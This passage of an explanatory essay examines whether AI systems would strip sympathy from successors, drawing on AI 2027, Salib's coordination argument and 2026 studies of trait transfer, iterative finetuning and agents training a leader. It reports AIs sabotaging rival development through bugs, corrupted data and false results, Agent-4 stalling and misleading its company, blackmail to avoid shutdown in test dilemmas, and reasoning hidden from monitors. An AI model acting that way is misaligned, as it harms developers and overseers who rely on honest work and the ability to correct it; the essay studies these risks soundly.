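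Filan objected that if each AI wanted power for itself, Agent-5 might want to take over from Agent-4. This is the same problem as with "clips that I make". The scenario avoids it by giving Agent-5 a goal that refers to Agent-4 rather than to whichever agent holds the goal. In the steel example, a successor that wanted "clips that the original makes" would leave the steel with the original.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that this could happen so quickly, and gives a 7% chance that Agent-4 could align a successor well enough in a month and a 21% chance that it would believe it had. Gatlen says both figures are guesses. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to stall until a rival forces it to go ahead. It might, for example, let a flaw develop in Agent-5, report the flaw to the company, and propose more safety research. *AI 2027* is fiction, so it isn't evidence that an AI could align its successor,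 but it illustrates how an AI could share Salib's worry and treat it as a research problem instead of a reason to stop.

### When others may go ahead

One AI's refusal would achieve little if another AI built the successor. Salib argues that AIs could coordinate to hold back more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and there would be few of them at first. He suggests the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as everyone else does.

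He thinks AIs might even stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results. They would have an extra motive because people usually stop running old models when better ones arrive.

Showing code would help only if the other AI could understand it, and Salib himself says that learned goals are unreadable. Gatlen argues that if AIs agreed to build a joint successor, a weaker AI could not tell whether a stronger one was deceiving it, and there would be no stronger third party to enforce the agreement. A promise not to build a successor in secret would face the same problems.

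The commenter faul_sname made a simpler objection in reply to *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025). If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor that might not serve their goals, the remaining one will build it. Even if each of the 100 AIs independently had only a 1% chance of going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

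KvmanThinking answered that an agent with any goals would want its successor to pursue them. faul_sname replied that an existing language-model agent told to speed up a piece of code will rearrange the calculations and test the result, but is very unlikely to check whether the code will help train a rival. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that a long process of self-modification should end in agents that guard their goals, but could start from something much less coherent, such as a language model or a human. If so, an AI might build several generations of successors before any of them guarded its goals closely enough to stop.

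Developers may also leave an AI no choice. When Salib first posted his paper in 2023, he wrote that GPT-4 did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Two years later, in the KvmanThinking discussion, Josh Snider noted that companies had already used earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help create the current ones. He expected developers to make AIs work on self-improvement as soon as the AIs were capable of it.

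An AI that expects others to build a successor has less reason to refuse to build one itself. Suppose it values the present situation at 1, a future under a more capable successor that shares its goals at 3, and a future under one that doesn't at 0. If nobody else will build a successor, it should build one only if the chance that its successor will share its goals is above 1 in 3. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that someone else will build one that doesn't share its goals, refusing is worth only 0.1, so a chance above 1 in 30 is enough. Competition can therefore lead Salib's cautious AI to accept much worse odds without any change in its goals.

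### A successor without sympathy

Salib does not discuss social drives, but his argument gives the research AGI a selfish reason to refuse to build a callous successor, as well as the moral objection that comes from sympathy. A successor without sympathy would have no built-in reason to spare its maker. It might keep its maker running while that was useful, then delete it when the laboratory ran short of computing power or when the maker seemed likely to switch the successor off.

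This reason applies only to an original that cares whether it survives. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, and only the collective tries to preserve itself. A brain-like AGI might be just as indifferent if its laboratory often paused and restarted it.

Leaving sympathy in the successor would not guarantee the original's safety either. If the successor's social drives responded only to people, as Byrnes would prefer, it could delete the original to free computers for vaccine research. But the original might not object. Salib notes that an AI might gladly accept being replaced by a successor that perfectly served its highest priorities. Sympathy makes this easier, because an AI that wants patients to recover need not care who cures them.

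Approval Reward is closer to the goal "clips that I make". The original wants people to think well of *it*, and a faithful copy would want them to think well of the copy, so the two might compete for credit for the vaccine. A copy without Approval Reward would gradually lose interest in the credit, so in this respect it would threaten the original less than a faithful copy would.

The selfish reason is also weaker if the copy is no more capable than the original. Salib's argument is about successors that can defeat their makers, and removing sympathy does not by itself make a mind smarter. An original that controlled the copy's computers might feel safe. But giving the copy extra computing power to speed up the vaccine work, or letting it improve itself, would make the original less safe, and a callous copy would have reason to ask for both.

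The three abilities might also arrive in a different order than Salib expects if the modification removes a drive. Making an AI more capable takes expert knowledge, but deleting Sympathy Reward might take only a small edit to a separate piece of code. An AGI might be able to make that edit well before it understood the danger. This would matter most if the AGI edited itself, because it would then have to understand the danger before its learned compassion faded.

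| | Editing in place | Copy of similar ability | More capable successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the original face a rival? | No | Yes, but it may be able to contain it | Yes, and the rival may win |
| Who can undo the change? | The laboratory, or the changed mind if it still wants to | The original | The original, but only while it keeps control |

Fear of a rival could therefore push the research AGI towards editing itself in place, the route that is hardest to reverse. If it cared mainly about its own survival, and counted the edited mind as itself, this would look safer than creating a competitor. If it cared mainly about patients, it would have more reason to work on a copy and accept the risk to itself, since the unaltered original could still object if the copy began to harm them.

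## Language models that train other language models

People already use language models to do much of the work of building successor models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but worked fully autonomously on none of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or at least 21,000.

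The evaluator METR tried to measure how much this speeds up AI development at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

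Existing models increasingly write the code and training data that go into later ones. People still decide what each new Claude should value, so none of this shows an AI choosing its successor's drives.

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training then shapes how it responds. Its helpfulness and its refusals are learned dispositions. Experiments on language models can show what happens to learned dispositions, which a modified copy would inherit, when one model trains another. They can't show what would follow from deleting Sympathy Reward, because a language model, unlike Byrnes's brain-like AGI, has no steering subsystem that would keep rewarding sympathy for as long as it ran. Many of the experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The result is a modified copy, because the original file still exists,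 and researchers can measure the same trait in both.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Researchers call a model that writes training data a "teacher" and a model that learns from that data a "student". Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass from teacher to student through data unrelated to that trait. They first described the effect, "subliminal learning", in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

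Researchers instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favourite animal or tree, and then had it write nothing but numbers. They used those numbers to train a second model, the student. When later prompted, the student mentioned its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The preference was also passed on through computer code.

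The same thing happened with a teacher that gave harmful answers. The researchers removed any of its number sequences that had negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers.

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student are the same model, for example when both are GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues do not know how the numbers carry the trait. They also point out that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and sympathy would be much more complicated.

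Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites related experiments in which the data did mention the target of the teacher model's preference. A student model trained on the teacher's answers picked up the preference, even though another model had filtered the data, looking for that specific target.

For the research AGI, these results make the difference between a modified copy and a new design less clear. An original in a hurry would give a new design years of its notes and worked solutions to learn from. If both started from the same untrained parameters, even notes about protein chemistry might pass on some of the original's sympathy in a way no reader could detect. Different starting parameters would probably prevent most of this hidden transfer. Notes in which the original openly weighed the volunteers' safety could still teach the new design to do the same.

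The transfer could also run from the copy to the original. An original that had made a callous copy would have reason to learn from the copy's vaccine research, and the two would be as closely related as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. If the original trained on what the copy wrote, it might lose the unaltered values it needs to judge the copy. The risk is smaller if the original only reads the copy's reports without training on them, because Cloud and colleagues trained their students to reproduce the teacher's output.

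### Training each generation on the last one's output

A single transfer says little about a long line of successors. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained lines of models in which each generation learned from text written by the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

The researchers tracked seven traits: misalignment, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", and pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia. In each experiment, they gave a model one trait with a small set of examples, had that model write new examples, trained the next model on them, and repeated the cycle.

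Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait in every generation on a scale of 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted the trait as having grown if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model that had it. The results depended mostly on the training method and on where each cycle started.

| Training method | Each cycle starts from | What happened |
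| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the previous model's answers | The initial model | Traits mostly held steady or faded, with rare exceptions that included lucky, bliss and sycophancy |
| Learning from documents the previous model wrote | The initial model | Bliss, misalignment and Nvidia pessimism mostly held or faded, and a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preferring the previous model's answers to the initial model's | The previous model | Lucky and bliss grew, in some runs to an extreme |
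| The same preference training | The initial model | Traits mostly did not grow |

Under imitation, traits did not grow reliably. The lucky trait grew when the researchers began with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but when they began with 26, it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. They repeated some of the successful runs ten times from the same first model, using different random numbers. Lucky did not grow in any of its repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. With enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger.

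Growth also tended to ruin the models, and by the last cycles the luckiest one was answering almost entirely in emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a partial safeguard, since anyone would notice that such a model was broken.

Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, uses pairs of answers to teach a model to make one answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so each cycle moved the models further from the initial one. The models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences got much shorter. This was the only method tested that made a trait much stronger in models that still seemed to work.

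The difference makes sense if imitation loses a little of a trait in each generation. If each generation kept 90% of a trait, about 12% would remain after 20 generations. Continual preference training has no fixed target to copy, and each step adds to the last. The evidence comes from fairly small experiments, with 12 questions per trait.

A line of modified copies, each an edit of the one before, resembles the continual case. If the research AGI always preferred the brisker of two trial plans, briskness could increase from copy to copy, and the latest copy might still look like a competent scientist. In these experiments, starting every cycle from the same point removed most of the growth, which supports Shulman's idea of resetting emulations to a saved state. But an original that wanted to remove a drive gradually would have to let each change build on the last, which could also strengthen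 any other trait its preferences happened to favour.

### When a judge picks what the model learns from

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project on two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, added a judge to choose among the model's answers, which the imitation experiments didn't have. The author first fine-tuned the models either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, the judge picked the best two, and the model trained on those. The author used separate prompts to measure the value again before the next round.

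Two quantities, both borrowed from the study of breeding, predicted what happened. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The rule is:

next value ≈ average value of the six answers + spread × agreement

The rule matches the result expected from choosing two out of six. If the values are normally distributed and the judge selects only on these values, the best two will average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean of all six.

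Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copy's answers average 0.80 on a scale of concern for volunteers, with a spread of 0.10. If a judge scores only speed, its scores might have a correlation of −0.5 with that concern, because faster plans are usually less careful. After one round the average falls to 0.75, even though the judge doesn't score concern for volunteers. If all six answers show the same concern, the spread is zero, and no judge can lower the average, however heavily it penalizes concern.

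Forecasts of a run's final value based only on first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming that the value would never change. The author also tested two interventions, each in a single experiment. In one run, the model's answers had become so uniform that its value had stopped changing, and adding answers from an unmodified model made it change again. In another, the taste for risk had climbed close to the maximum, and it fell after the author substituted a judge that always preferred the safer answer.

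Agreement was hard to predict over longer runs because it depends on the answers the judge chooses from, which keep changing during training. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, this was enough to strengthen some values and weaken others. An original could therefore start with a judge that did not select against sympathy, and several rounds later the same judge could be selecting against it.

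### Agents that fine-tuned their own leader

In all these experiments, people chose the trait. AI Village, a project in which AI models from several companies work together on open-ended goals, let the models choose when it asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a leader for themselves.

In AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents set modest goals for the model they would finetune to lead them. GPT-5.5 defined the leader as a manager who would hand out tasks. Opus 4.7 proposed a model with only 8 billion parameters and wrote ten scenarios with example replies, including one about being kind to an agent that had not answered for four hours. Gemini suggested a larger model, but Opus ignored the suggestion and told Kimi that the group had nearly agreed.

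Their first training set had 35 examples, including 25 from the Village's records, and no later version had more than 89. They got an 8-billion-parameter leader running on the tenth attempt. It sent a chat message but could not use any other tool.

On the third day the organisers told the agents to use the most capable model they could fine-tune, which was another Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted their existing Kimi to act like the leader they wanted and recorded 22 examples of what it said. They wanted a leader that was calm, concise and interested in evidence, and that would build consensus but still make decisions it could reverse. These traits mostly describe manner, and AI Village was surprised at how little concern the agents showed for what a leader might be able to do.

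The new leader had the others build a dashboard of Village statistics, and they worked on it for 20 hours over five days. The leader told them never to pause, often in capital letters. They could have voted it out at any time, but they kept praising it until the end.

This was a single run, the organisers intervened halfway through, and the leader was in charge of a harmless project. AI Village cannot establish whether the agents' low ambitions reflected a settled preference or just how their earlier work together had gone. Other agents might well have chosen differently.

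When AI Village asked separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini about good leadership, both argued against micromanagement, but the agents trained a leader that micromanaged them. A model may fail to pass its stated standards on to what it builds simply because it doesn't try. This did little harm here, because Kimi K2.6 already had dispositions from its own earlier training, and 22 examples probably didn't change most of them. A brain-like AGI that was equally careless about a new design would leave it without any social drives.

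### How far a trained disposition reaches

Even a careful trainer may not instill a disposition in a model that holds in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

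Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation 22% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
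| A larger set of those | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembles the test least, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them. It worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

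Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than later models did, so its blackmail score overstated how much its behavior had improved in general.

An original that wanted a callous copy could be misled in the same way. It might train the copy to approve fast vaccine trials and see it stop hesitating, even though the copy remained sympathetic in situations the training didn't cover. The copy might then balk at something the original hadn't thought to test, such as withdrawing treatment from a patient.

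A model's disposition can also depend on who it thinks it is. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. A sympathetic AGI that ran a copy of itself under another name, in a role where nobody expected kindness, might find the copy less sympathetic even though it had edited nothing. A brain-like AGI would be less likely to change this way if its sympathy came from a built-in reward that didn't depend on its name.

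Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea and got a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on the same number about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models differed in the expected order. In ordinary conversation, the two trained on documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the researchers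 found no significant difference among them.

The later training may explain why one effect lasted and the other faded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. That would fit Byrnes's view that a desire survives only while it keeps predicting reward. But the two studies also used different models and documents, so comparing them cannot show whether the later training caused the difference.

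What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An original model trying to pass its sympathy on to a newly designed successor could therefore give it all the right examples, and the successor could still learn other values from them.

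Anthropic has not found a general solution. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An original that judged a copy by its written reasoning would therefore miss more and more of the reasoning that mattered, and would need to examine the copy's internal activity.

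### Removing a trait on purpose

Deliberate removal may still succeed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten unwanted traits in other models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and tried to improve the model's scores on public tests of the trait without making the model less capable.

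The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So an AI can already weaken a chosen trait in another model.

These agents were removing faults, and they had a good test for each one. The research AGI would have to write its own test for sympathy. It might then suppress the behaviour it measured but leave the underlying disposition in place, as happened when Anthropic trained on near-copies of its test. Forethought suspects this pattern is general. It expects developers can change narrow, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change quickly from one generation to the next.

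This resistance to removal offers limited comfort to people who want an AGI's sympathy to last. A broad disposition may survive a clumsy attempt to remove it, but only in some contexts, which could leave an AGI gentle towards colleagues and indifferent to volunteers. In the experiments, traits also changed when nobody meant them to. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a likely case, because users tend to prefer agreeable answers and a company that keeps updating one model on their preferences could make it steadily more agreeable. An AGI with Approval Reward might also produce increasingly agreeable successors if it built each one to please the people who had liked the last.

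A language model's disposition can stay the same once training stops, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning from its rewards after being modified. If the original weakened a copy's compassion but left Sympathy Reward in place, the compassion would probably grow back as the copy dealt with patients. If the original also deleted the reward, any compassion that survived the training would gradually fade.
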